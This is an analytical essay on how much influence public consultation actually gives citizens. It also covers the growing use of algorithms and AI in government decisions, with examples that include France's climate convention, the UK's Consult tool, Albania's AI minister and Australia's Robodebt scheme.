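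At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, an official asked 300 residents to raise their hands for or against a health clinic and called this "participation in planning", although residents had not helped draft the proposal. In Denver, by contrast, planners thought that poor residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. The residents explained that the shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques. The planners dropped the education scheme and agreed to set up credit institutions.

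Both cases involved consultation, but only the Denver residents changed the plan. The difference is easier to describe if influence means a change in the probability of an outcome because people were heard:

influence = P(outcome if people are heard) − P(outcome if they are not)

Counting the proposals that a government adopts can overestimate or underestimate the influence of the people it consulted. Suppose a council is 90 per cent likely to build a playground, and a consultation raises this to 95 per cent. Residents will probably get their playground, but their influence is only 5 percentage points. If another consultation raises a library's chance of survival from 10 to 40 per cent, its supporters had six times as much influence, even if the library still closes.

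Dean (2017), in *Beyond radicalism and resignation*, objects that the ladder judges all participation by a single standard, the redistribution of power. Officials may also consult people to learn from them, for example about what it is like to live in poverty, and he thinks this can be legitimate even if the officials keep the power to decide. But what they learn must be able to change the decision, because information about a plan's faults is of little use once the plan is final.

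### When being heard helps and when it hurts

People who can state their case before a decision tend to think the procedure is fairer and to accept the result more readily, even if they dislike it. Psychologists call this the fair-process effect. One explanation is that an authority shows respect by asking. In an experiment published in 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some students comment on a work target only after the experimenter had set it. These students still thought the procedure was fairer than students who could not comment did, but less fair than students who commented before the decision did.

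The opposite reaction is called the frustration effect. People who have given their views expect to make a difference, so they may resent an unfair result more than people who never had the chance to speak. The idea goes back to experiments on voice and unfair pay that the psychologist Robert Folger began publishing in 1977. A later experiment by Folger and colleagues found the effect when participants learned that their peers also considered the result unfair.

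*Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) describes a similar result from Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, who proposed the theory of stealth democracy. Participants watched another person divide $20, keeping $17 and leaving them $3. Those who had been able to comment beforehand thought the divider was less fair and were less satisfied than those who had not. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse concluded that having a voice is "not just neutral, it is deleterious" when a selfish decision-maker seems to ignore it.

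The students in the 1990 experiment had no reason to think the experimenter gained by ignoring them, whereas the divider plainly did gain by ignoring people. This suggests that being heard helps when the decision-maker seems sincere and has promised little. It is more likely to hurt when people have been led to expect influence, or when the decision-maker gains by ignoring them. The political scientist Stacy Ulbig reached a related conclusion in *Voice Is Not Enough* (2008), that a say in government has to come with influence over what it does.

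### Procedures and results

Most laboratory studies of voice concern decisions about one person. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reports 27 experiments that tested whether fair procedures also make people accept policies that affect a whole group. The experiments took place in Sweden, mostly with high school students. In some, participants read about a decision such as whether to ban religious symbols in schools. In others, the researchers gave real school classes an average of about $290, which each class could donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. They varied how the decision was made and compared the result with what each participant had wanted.

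People's acceptance of a decision depended far more on whether they got the result they wanted than on how the decision was made. In an experiment with adult travellers at Gothenburg station, acceptance of a decision on religious symbols was 0.10 higher when citizens decided by referendum than when officials decided. It was 0.40 higher when people got the result they preferred. In a survey of 1,001 Swedes about a local ban on begging, a referendum raised acceptance by only 0.02, which could be due to chance, while getting the preferred result raised it by 0.42.

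Two of the classroom experiments tested the effect of voice by allowing or forbidding discussion before the decision. When an expert decided, discussion raised the perceived fairness of the procedure by 0.17 and students' acceptance of the decision by 0.015. When the class voted, discussion had no clear effect on either. The experiments involved 118 and 96 students, so they cannot rule out a moderate effect in either direction. But they do show that consultation can improve people's opinion of a procedure without making them much more willing to accept the result.

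Esaiasson and colleagues also found that people judged the same procedure fairer when they liked its outcome. So if a survey finds that people who call a consultation fair also accept its result, that is weak evidence that the consultation persuaded them. Fair procedures might still build trust in an authority over many years, which these experiments did not test.

### Citizens' panels whose advice is ignored

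Most people will only read about a consultation in the news. Van Dijk and Lefevere tested how such readers react in an experiment with 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Participants read a newspaper-style article about a decision on how to spend an extra €10 million on transport. In some versions, the government had convened a minipublic, a group of 50 randomly chosen citizens who heard from experts, discussed the options and recommended two measures. The government then adopted both, one or neither. In other versions, it decided without a minipublic.

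The table compares the minipublic with a government that discussed the measures only internally. All answers were on seven-point scales.

| Measure of support | Both recommendations adopted | Neither adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the process | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| Willingness to accept the decision | +0.45 | −0.53 |
| Trust in the government on transport | +0.20 | −0.26 |
| General trust in the government | No significant change | −0.24 |

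A government lost about as much support by ignoring its minipublic as it gained by following it. Ignoring the minipublic also damaged general trust, while following it did not improve trust. The measures in each article were drawn at random, so a preference for the minipublic's choices is unlikely to explain the losses.

Adopting one of the two recommendations also left support 0.15 to 0.32 points lower than having no minipublic. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it may matter most in practice. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD review of 55 minipublics in which governments implemented all the recommendations in about 40% of cases, some in about 50% and none in about 10%. In a study of 39 participatory processes in Spain, about 80% led to partial implementation. If the Flemish result holds elsewhere, partial implementation, the most common response to public advice, could leave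 the wider public less satisfied than no consultation would.

The experiment's results call for caution because the participants were volunteers from an online panel with too many men, older people and graduates, and they answered immediately after reading an invented article. The experiment also did not vary whether the government gave good reasons for rejecting the advice.

### Participation and frustration in Spanish cities

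People who give their time to a consultation have more reason to be disappointed than people who only read about it in a newspaper. In *Participatory Frustration*, Fernandez-Martínez, García-Espín and Jiménez-Sánchez (2019) studied three advisory councils and three cases of participatory budgeting, in which residents propose and choose public projects. They conducted 50 interviews in 2015 with politicians, officials and members of local associations. Frustration was a significant result in five of the six cases.

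It arose when politicians promised too much at the start, when the rules did not suit the associations taking part, when the city failed to carry out what participants had chosen, or when a new government cancelled the process.

One city near Barcelona let residents allocate €4 million, and 7,600 people voted. A group of young skateboarders campaigned for a €380,000 skate park, found architects to help design it and came second. In 2011 the mayor announced that the city would not build it, citing the economic crisis. Three years later the skaters still refused to work with the council. The council moved the winning project, a shelter for homeless people, to a different neighbourhood after local protests, and residents there objected too.

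By the ladder's standard, participatory budgeting gave these residents more power than an ordinary consultation. That made the refusal worse, because they could see exactly which promise the council had broken. The one process that avoided frustration was a much more modest council in Andalusia that oversaw the city's volunteering policy. Its members had spent a year helping to write its rules and knew what it could do, and the city carried out what they agreed. A former councillor explained that there was no frustration "because nothing special was ever called for".

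Governments can avoid frustration by consulting people only on small matters. Fernandez-Martínez and colleagues cite research on more than 600 proposals from Spanish participatory processes. Local governments carried out almost two-thirds of them at least partly, but the proposals that required the largest changes were the least likely to succeed. A high rate of adoption may therefore mean that participants asked for things the council was willing to do anyway.

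The interviews cannot show how common frustration is, because the researchers chose intensive cases and interviewed many members of associations, who tend to be more critical. The researchers suggest that frustration could spread into a general belief that taking part is useless, but they did not measure this. The University of Sydney's *Do online consultations make citizens more satisfied with local democracy* (2024) reports more favourable results. Online consultation often raised satisfaction with local authorities, but one group became less satisfied, probably because its members had expected to make more of a difference.

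Many people already expect little from consultation. In a 2025 survey reported in the OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026), only 32 per cent thought that their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation. Thirty-nine per cent thought that taking part in one had at least moderate influence, compared with 68 per cent for voting. Low expectations protect a government from the frustration effect, because people who expect little are less likely to be disappointed. But they also reflect low external efficacy, so a government should not welcome them.

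### France's Citizens' Convention for Climate

President Emmanuel Macron raised expectations much higher. After the yellow vest protests, which began over a fuel tax, his government chose 150 people by lot and asked them how France could cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". They met from October 2019 to June 2020. Macron promised to send their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations. The promise covered only this next step, since parliament could still reject or amend the proposals, but it was easy to hear it as a promise to adopt them.

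The convention made 149 proposals. How many France adopted depends on who was counting and when.

| Who counted | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Macron | June 2020 | 146 accepted, 3 rejected |
| The government | 2021 | More than 100 carried out wholly or partly |
| *Reporterre*, an environmental news site | March 2021 | About 10 per cent taken up unchanged, more than half rejected |

The three proposals that Macron rejected at once were a tax on dividends, a motorway speed limit of 110 km/h and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Ministers and parliament later weakened many of the others. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train took less than four hours, but the climate law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours. The government could count this proposal as partly carried out, even if critics could say that the law had removed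 most of its effect. In December 2020 Macron said that a text did not become the Bible or the Koran because 150 citizens had written it.

The members met again in February 2021 to judge the government's response. On average, they gave it 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken their proposals into account, and 2.5 for whether its decisions would bring the emissions target closer. But they gave 7.7 to the idea that citizens' conventions could improve democracy. They were frustrated with the government but had not been put off taking part, a more hopeful reaction than that of the Spanish skaters.

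None of these counts measures influence. France already had legal targets for cutting emissions, so it might have introduced some of the measures without the convention. The counts also miss the convention's influence on proposals that failed. The convention proposed adding environmental protection to the first article of the constitution, and the National Assembly voted for an amendment, but the Senate would not agree to the wording and the government dropped the plan in July 2021. Like the supporters of the library, the members had probably made their preferred outcome more likely, even though it did not happen.

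### Software that reads the responses

The French convention had 150 members whom ministers could meet in person. An open consultation can attract tens of thousands of written responses, and governments have begun to use AI to sort them. The British government's tool, Consult, uses a language model to find recurring themes in the answers to each question. Officials edit the list, the software assigns each response to one or more themes, and officials check the results.

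Its first live use, in 2025, was on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, which drew more than 2,000 responses. The British government said that the results were nearly identical to those of officials. Its evaluation gave an F1 score of about 0.76, where 1 would mean perfect agreement with human reviewers. The score combines precision, the share of the software's labels that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct labels that it finds:

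F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose reviewers find a theme in 100 responses. The software finds it in 90, of which 72 are among the reviewers' 100. Precision is 0.80, recall is 0.72 and F1 is 0.76. The software has missed 28 responses and wrongly included 18, but its total of 90 is close to the reviewers' 100. Its summary can therefore look nearly identical to an official's even though it has misread many individual responses.

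These errors do little harm if they are random and officials only want to know roughly how many people raised a point. They do more harm if the software tends to misread people who write in dialect, in a second language or at great length. Human reviewers also make mistakes and disagree with one another, so their labels are an imperfect standard. Reviewers who start from the software's answers may also accept some that they would not have chosen themselves.

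The savings are large. Later in 2025, the government reported that Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, at a cost of £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. If they had looked at every response, they would have had less than two seconds for each.

A summary by theme can lose the detail that gives a response its influence. In Denver, the residents' explanation that shopkeepers gave credit changed the plan. Software might have filed that explanation under "local shops" along with complaints about prices, and the planners would have seen a total that seemed to support consumer education. An argument that only one person makes may expose a fault that would make the policy fail, but it will never be a common theme. Officials who read responses themselves may also come to understand a problem differently, which is hard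 to do from a table of totals.

Panagopoulou (2025) warns more generally in *Artificial intelligence and democracy* that relying on algorithms to find patterns in datasets too large for people to analyse can worsen imbalances of power. In a consultation, whoever chooses the themes used to group responses partly decides what the public is reported to have said.

Using software to read responses could also weaken the fair-process effect. If people value consultation because the effort shows that the government cares about their views, they may value it less when they learn that no person read their response. But officials have long passed large consultations to contractors or junior staff, and ministers have often seen only a summary. Software could improve on that if officials also used it to find unusual arguments and then read those responses in full.

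### What a reply would have to show

After a consultation, governments often publish a reply that lists what people said and what the government will do. This shows where the two agree, but not whether the responses affected the decision. To show that, the reply would also have to include what the government intended before the consultation, which parts were still open to change, which arguments led to each change, and why the government rejected the others.

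In its reply on the welfare check, the government might explain that officials had planned to stop payments when a claimant failed to answer one letter, but will now telephone first because several people living in hostels wrote that their post often arrived late. It would add that most respondents also wanted a longer deadline, which it refused because of the cost, and would give the figure. A claimant could check this account against the original plan if the government had published that plan before the consultation began.

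A government could still cheat by publishing a harsh plan that it never meant to carry out and then softening it after the consultation. In a better test, officials would record a provisional decision before reading the responses and a final one afterwards, and would do this for many consultations. If the two decisions almost never differed, the responses would have had little influence. Officials might also read a random half of the responses first, then see whether the other half ever changed their minds.

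Good explanations do seem to affect how people react. Esaiasson and two colleagues combined a survey experiment with a study of a real case and found that listening and explaining increased acceptance more than following majority opinion did, as long as people believed that politicians had paid attention to them. Those who disliked the decision were hard to convince. The finding gives governments a reason to explain well instead of changing anything. With a language model, a department could send each of 50,000 people a courteous reply addressing their points, at very little cost and without changing the policy.

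## How public decisions pass to algorithms and AI systems

Software that sorts or answers consultation responses leaves the decision to officials. Governments also use software to make decisions, and some offices have done so since the 1980s. They began with routine decisions about money, which officials could turn into fixed rules, and have since moved on to matters that used to need judgement.

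### From caseworker to system

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, trace this change in the Dutch system of student grants. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials who deal with applicants in person make the decisions. Dutch officials judged whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough, and treated a grant more as a favour than as a right. They estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes rang students to ask how they were getting on. They could also be arbitrary, and might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could afford to study without a grant.

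Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Printed letters required a standard layout, which required fixed categories of decision, and those categories determined what information officials collected. To automate each step, officials therefore had to standardise the one before it. By the early 1980s the office had become a screen-level bureaucracy. An official was still formally responsible for every application but in practice pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the case only if the student lodged an objection.

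A system-level bureaucracy no longer employs even typists to enter data. From about 1996, students increasingly entered their own details, and the grants office connected its system to those of the tax authorities and municipalities. The remaining staff design and maintain the system, manage its output, or handle questions and objections.

Students benefited from this in some ways. A computer does not consider whether a student came by car, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research showing that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert systems fully supported them. The disadvantage is that unforeseen circumstances no longer count. Dutch speeding fines went through the same change in 1990. A driver who could show that a traffic sign had been missing might previously have received a lower fine, but the new law did not allow this.

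### Thresholds and data as policy

When caseworkers lose discretion, much of it passes to the people who design the system, who must decide what a vague term in the law means before the software can apply it. The designers of the student grants system wrote their interpretation of the travel expense rules into an algorithm, and a court later rejected that interpretation. Connecting two databases can also change policy. If the tax office and the grants office define income differently, adopting a single definition is efficient, but some students will then gain or lose money without any debate in parliament. Australia's Robodebt scheme later went wrong because of a similar mismatch.

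Many newer systems estimate risk instead of applying a rule, so somebody has to decide how much risk justifies acting. Suppose a benefits office has 100,000 claimants, and 1,000 of them are committing fraud. Software gives each claimant a score from 0 to 100, and investigators examine everyone who scores above a threshold. The figures in the table are invented.

| Threshold | Fraudulent claimants investigated | Innocent claimants investigated | Innocent share of investigations |
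|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 400 | 990 | 71% |
| 80 | 600 | 2,970 | 83% |
| 70 | 750 | 7,920 | 91% |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 exposes 200 more frauds and puts 1,980 more innocent people under investigation, about ten for each extra fraud. Lowering it further to 70 means investigating 33 innocent people for each extra fraud.

Most of the people investigated are innocent at every threshold, mainly because fraud is rare. If q is the share of claimants who commit fraud, h the share of them who score above the threshold and f the share of innocent claimants who do, then

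innocent share = (1 − q)f / ((1 − q)f + qh)

At a threshold of 80, the software flags 60 per cent of claimants who are committing fraud (h = 0.60) and 3 per cent of those who are not (f = 0.03). If 5 per cent of claimants were committing fraud instead of 1 per cent, it would flag slightly more guilty people than innocent ones. If an office copies a threshold from a place with more fraud, a larger share of the people it investigates will therefore be innocent, even if the software is equally accurate in both places.

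A manager with enough investigators for 3,600 cases a year might set the threshold at 80 just to give them a full workload. The staffing budget would then determine how many innocent people are investigated.

The choice of data can have the same effect as moving the threshold for only some people. Suppose the designers add ten points to the score of anyone who has changed address in the past year, and that 9,000 innocent claimants have done so. Those claimants now reach the threshold of 80 with only 70 points from everything else. If their other scores resemble everyone else's, the number of them under investigation rises from 270 to 720. The office could still truthfully say it uses one threshold for everybody. It might have a good reason for the extra points if people who have recently moved commit more fraud, but whether that justifies 450 more investigations of innocent people is a political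 question.

### Language models as advisers, drafters and agents

Bovens and Zouridis expected automation mainly where a law has an "if/then" structure, such as a grant that depends on income. A law that tells officials to weigh several interests is much harder to turn into a decision tree. Language models weaken this limit, because a designer can now give a model a student's letter and ask whether the parents are unwilling to pay, which Dutch caseworkers once had to judge for themselves. But no designer has written the rule that settles the case. The answer depends on the model's training and the wording of the instructions, so even the people who set up the system may be unable to state the rule it follows.

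Some uses of AI leave the final decision with a person. Ulf Kristersson, then prime minister of Sweden, said in 2025 that he often consulted ChatGPT for a second opinion. France uses AI to help draft replies to people's comments on public services, but civil servants keep control of final decisions, according to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026). ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini model draft regulations. Officials can change such a draft, but busy editors will leave many of its small choices alone. American agencies must usually invite public comments on a proposed rule. If one model drafts the rule and another summarises the comments, few officials may ever think through the whole rule.

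AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves, can take over more of the work. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that finds a person's records, fills in an application for a housing subsidy and submits it. More advanced systems could make preliminary decisions in routine cases and pass ambiguous ones to an official. Someone must then set another threshold, the level of uncertainty at which the system hands over a case.

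Utah's AI prescribing pilot reduces human involvement in stages. Since October 2026, a system from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. In Bovens and Zouridis's terms, the pilot moves from screen-level to system-level bureaucracy within a few hundred patients.

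A hundred patients is a small test. If one prescription in 100 were seriously wrong, there would be a 37 per cent chance that the first 100 contained no serious errors. By the 500th patient that chance would be below 1 per cent, so the second stage is much more informative if the physician notices the mistakes. Acne creams are a sensible place to start because most errors can be corrected, but the same timetable would be harder to defend for decisions about bail.

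### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system that had been a virtual assistant on the government's website, as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". The German broadcaster DW found that Diella did not appear in the decree approving the cabinet. The decree made Rama responsible for establishing and running the "virtual minister", which had no legal existence of its own. A lawyer in Vox News' *What happens to responsibility when power has no human face?* argued that the constitution requires a minister to be a natural person accountable to citizens. According to Channels TV, the opposition leader, Sali Berisha, asked who would control Diella, and his party boycotted the vote on the government's programme.

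Diella seems to have had little to do with actual tenders at first. In a speech published by the government's Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said work on the new electronic procurement system was only about to begin. Diella was to draw on more than 40 public registers and oversee technical specifications and the evaluation of bids, while people would still make the decisions. In another release from the agency, the economy minister said the target for bringing AI into procurement was autumn of the following year. But according to a November 2026 headline on the news site 24 Orë, Rama was aiming for procurement conducted entirely through AI.

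So far, Albania is better evidence of depoliticization in speech than of delegation. Presenting tenders as incorruptible suggests that they no longer involve political choices, but Rama formally gained responsibility for Diella rather than giving any up. The system also depends on the people who build and run it, and the agency that created it is under investigation over rigged tenders, according to 24 Orë, which relays a report by the investigative journalism network OCCRP. If officials can rig a tender, they may also be able to influence the data and criteria in a system that evaluates bids. Albania's existing guidance on AI would do little to prevent this. AHC and SCIDEV's *AI and Human Rights* (2025) says the guidance is advisory and has no oversight mechanisms.

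### AI systems compared with independent agencies

Ministers might defend delegating to an AI system with the same arguments they use for a central bank or a medicines regulator. A 2026 handbook chapter by Bertsou and co-authors compares delegation to human experts with delegation to AI. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) summarise its argument in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*: both promise efficient, evidence-based decisions, but AI can make those decisions harder to understand, question and hold to account. The table describes typical arrangements, though the details depend on how a government sets up each one.

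| | Independent agency | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A law sets its aims and powers | Often a contract, technical settings and instructions |
| Expertise | Specialists whom other specialists can challenge | Patterns learned from data, which can fail in unfamiliar cases |
| Reasons | Officials publish and defend them | Software can generate them, but they may not explain the result |
| Dismissal | Government can replace the head, sometimes only when a term ends | Only the managers, designers or supplier can lose their positions |
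| Reversal | Usually requires a change in the law | Easy on paper, but hard once experienced staff have left |

The mandate may be the most important difference between independent agencies and software. Parliament usually has to pass a law to create an independent agency, whereas a department can often buy software without a vote and change its settings whenever it likes. A minister could then influence thousands of decisions while appearing to have left them to a neutral system. Burnham claims that depoliticization can increase political control, and this kind of software fits that claim better than most independent agencies do.

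The threat of dismissal may lead an agency's head to do a better job, but it has no effect on software. Wuttke and colleagues point out that an AI system can depart from a government's aims without any self-interest, because of biased data or a badly defined objective. Testing is a better remedy for these problems than the threat of replacement. Someone still has to face consequences if the tests are poor, but responsibility can easily become unclear when a ministry writes the instructions, a contractor builds the system and another company supplies the model.

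*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of the reasons behind AI decisions. It suggests that courts and the US Congress could use AI to evaluate an agency's decisions cheaply, and that research into the internal workings of models might let people examine their reasoning more deeply than they can examine human thought. This is a serious point in favour of AI, since officials, too, give reasons that do not match their motives. An overseer can also rerun a model with one fact changed, such as the claimant's address, to see whether the result changes, a controlled test that is impossible with an official's decision.

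The same paper argues that AI aligned with the public good would need less oversight. But people disagree about what the public good requires. An AI system could pursue a government's aims perfectly and still leave open how many innocent claimants it is acceptable to investigate for each fraud it finds.

Delegation to an automated system becomes harder to reverse as the system succeeds. A department that automates its claims will probably let experienced caseworkers go, and after a few years it may have nobody who could take the work back. The department may also depend on one supplier. Wuttke and colleagues compare this to the "competence-control dilemma" in research on delegation, where an agent that knows much more than its principal becomes difficult to monitor or overrule. The problem is milder with a central bank, since its economists would still be available if parliament took back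 the bank's powers.

### Whether people feel they lose control

In a UK experiment, Wuttke and colleagues tested how people react to this kind of delegation. They analysed answers from 1,198 members of an online panel, who each read about tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions in random order. Some descriptions had human officials doing the work, while others had AI doing routine tasks with clear benefits. Three further versions kept these benefits but added a problem: the government could no longer manage without AI, people could not properly challenge its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them. The researchers chose the version at random for each topic, then asked about trust in government, loss of control and whether the state should use more or less AI.

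Compared with the description of human officials, the purely favourable description raised trust from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. It also increased the feeling of having lost control by 0.36 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.48). One of the two statements used to measure this feeling was that "anonymous forces beyond my control" make decisions that affect the respondent's life. Trust rose while the sense of having a say fell, as one would expect from the distinction between output and input legitimacy.

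The descriptions that mentioned a problem had much larger effects. The average score for loss of control was 4.14 with human officials and between 5.36 and 5.43 when people read about dependence, a lack of ways to challenge decisions, or opacity. The share of people above the midpoint of the scale rose from 45 per cent to 82 per cent in the version about dependence. Trust fell below its level with human officials, even though these versions mentioned the same benefits as the favourable one. After reading them, between 66 and 71 per cent of people wanted the state to use less AI.

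Wuttke and colleagues use the term "failure by success" for the danger that a government introduces AI because it works well, uses it more widely, and then loses public confidence once people notice how hard it has become to understand or reverse. The experiment shows how people react to a warning about this, not how they react as it happens over several years. The warnings also covered the faults of AI systems but not those of human officials, who can be biased and may also be difficult to challenge. Participants might have felt powerless too if they had read about a human office with a two-year backlog of appeals.

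The experiment also had no version in which an independent agency made the decisions, so it cannot show whether people felt a loss of control because of AI or because the decisions were made outside ordinary government. The obvious next step would be to add such an agency, with the same benefits and problems as the AI. This would help show how far research on central banks and regulators applies to government by AI.

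### What people expect from AI in government

Surveys also find that people expect AI to improve results but don't expect it to make the process fairer. In 2025, the OECD asked people in its member countries how confident they were that government use of AI would achieve six outcomes.

| Expected outcome | Share confident |
|---|---|
| Services better suited to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
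| Human oversight and final authority in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Transparency about how government uses AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

Thirty-five per cent of respondents were not confident of any of the six outcomes, and 22 per cent were confident of five or six. Only slightly more respondents believed that humans would keep final authority than doubted it. Individuals who trusted their public institutions were more optimistic about AI, but people in high-trust countries were not always more optimistic than people elsewhere. In Norway, for example, over 40 per cent had no confidence in any of the outcomes. A quarter of answers were neutral or "don't know", so many opinions could still change as people gain experience of these systems.

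Older surveys are mostly of historical interest. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported that a quarter of Europeans would prefer AI to politicians for policy decisions. Respondents answered before most people had used a language model, and may have been expressing dislike of politicians as much as confidence in AI. In a 2024 study cited in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), more than 60 per cent of the sample would accept decisions in which politicians had 75 per cent of the weight and AI had 25 per cent. People were more willing to give AI some weight in technical matters, but they still preferred human experts for those.

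*Conditional Values* (2026) finds that people who are open to expert decision-making also tend to view AI favourably. Governments might therefore expect people who already accept technocracy to accept AI most readily, though the preference for human experts suggests that they would not treat AI and human experts as interchangeable.

Keeping a person involved seems to increase public acceptance of AI in government, within limits. In the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, human input made people more willing to accept AI in public services, but cost and accuracy mattered more to them. *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* (2026), a case study of a widely accepted Australian government system, lists human discretion among six approaches that supported trust. Neither finding establishes that the person involved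 has real power, since the Dutch official who pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal would also have counted as human input.

People can also gain a sense of control over their data rather than over the decision. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) had 205 Swiss residents question a chatbot about upcoming referendums, then asked them to donate their conversations to help train an AI model. Some participants were given detailed settings for how researchers could use the data. The settings increased their sense of control, and many used them to restrict use, but about 92 per cent of all participants donated, with or without the settings. Choosing how long a government keeps their data gives people no say over what it decides. Wildemann and Ambach cite a review of more than 3,000 articles on public involvement in AI, which found that there is still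 limited research on whether involvement gives citizens any influence over decisions.

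## Scandals that made automated decisions political again

A government can automate a decision with little public argument, and the argument may start only after the system has harmed people. This is one form of repoliticization, the return of a delegated or settled matter to open political dispute. It happened in Australia over welfare debts, in the Netherlands over childcare benefits and in England over exam grades. None of the three systems was technically advanced, and the Australian one mostly did simple division. English ministers abandoned their grading model after four days, but both benefit systems continued for years after people had pointed out their flaws. The difference probably depended more on how easily people could see the error and how much the government stood to lose by admitting it than on how much harm each system did.

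### How Robodebt created debts

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and by law each payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that checked these reports against annual pay figures from the tax office. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, software divided the annual figure evenly across the period the employer had reported, which was often the whole year. The royal commission that later investigated the scheme describes this method in its overview, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

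Suppose Anna earns A$1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights of the year. In this simplified example, the benefit is $500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Anna claims it only while she is out of work and truthfully reports no earnings. The tax office has a record of $20,800 for the year, which the software divides by 26 to get $800 a fortnight.

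| | What happened | What the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $800 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $500 | $150 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $1,950 |
| Benefit paid | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $4,550 |

The department could then add a 10 per cent penalty, so Anna would owe $5,005 for having done nothing wrong. In general, if averaging reduces the benefit but not to zero, the false debt of someone who had no earnings while on benefit is

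n × t × (Y/26 − F)

where n is the number of fortnights on benefit, t is the rate at which earnings reduce the benefit, Y is the year's pay and F is the amount a person can earn before any reduction.

Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same every fortnight, but it goes wrong when work is irregular, which is when people are most likely to need the benefit. An analyst for the royal commission explained in Austaxpolicy that students were also at risk because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. If Anna's employer had given exact dates, the software would have spread her pay over only the 13 fortnights she worked and found no debt. But employers did not have to report dates more precise than the financial year.

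### Five years of warnings

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services were the first to object. In late 2014, before the scheme existed, they warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, that the scheme would need new legislation. He approved further work on it. The proposal to Cabinet in March did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was necessary. Ministers expected the wider package to save $1.7 billion over five years.

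Officials had previously checked about 20,000 files a year by hand, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the new online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, and some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector.

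Newspapers reported many of these cases that December and January, and a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister to explain why averaging gave wrong answers. The government responded by attacking its critics. The department paused the online system to improve it, then resumed using it after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April 2017 that the system followed the law. Ministers cited his report for the next two years. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation.

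Some people did win their cases. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department corrected the individual cases but otherwise ignored such rulings. An appeal would have made the rulings public, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, but the department did not appeal. In August 2018 a law firm sent officials a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, and they never had it finalized.

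Two Federal Court cases ended the practice. In the first, the department recalculated the woman's debt as zero, hoping to avoid a ruling. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who said in September 2019 that averaged pay alone could not establish a debt. In November the government stopped relying on averaged pay alone and settled the second case, in which the court declared the method inadequate.

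### Compensation without prosecutions

The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under $2,000 each, and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. It also settled a class action in 2020 for $112 million. The Labor Party promised a royal commission at the 2022 election and won. In July 2023 the commission, which could compel testimony and documents, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

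The commission's evidence led to a second settlement. In June 2026 a judge approved $475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each, and the scheme has now cost the government more than $2.4 billion (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). In September, Parliament passed a bill exempting these payments from income tests and other deductions (OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records its stages). People should receive the money before the end of the year (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). The company that financed the class action has gone to the appeals court over its share (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

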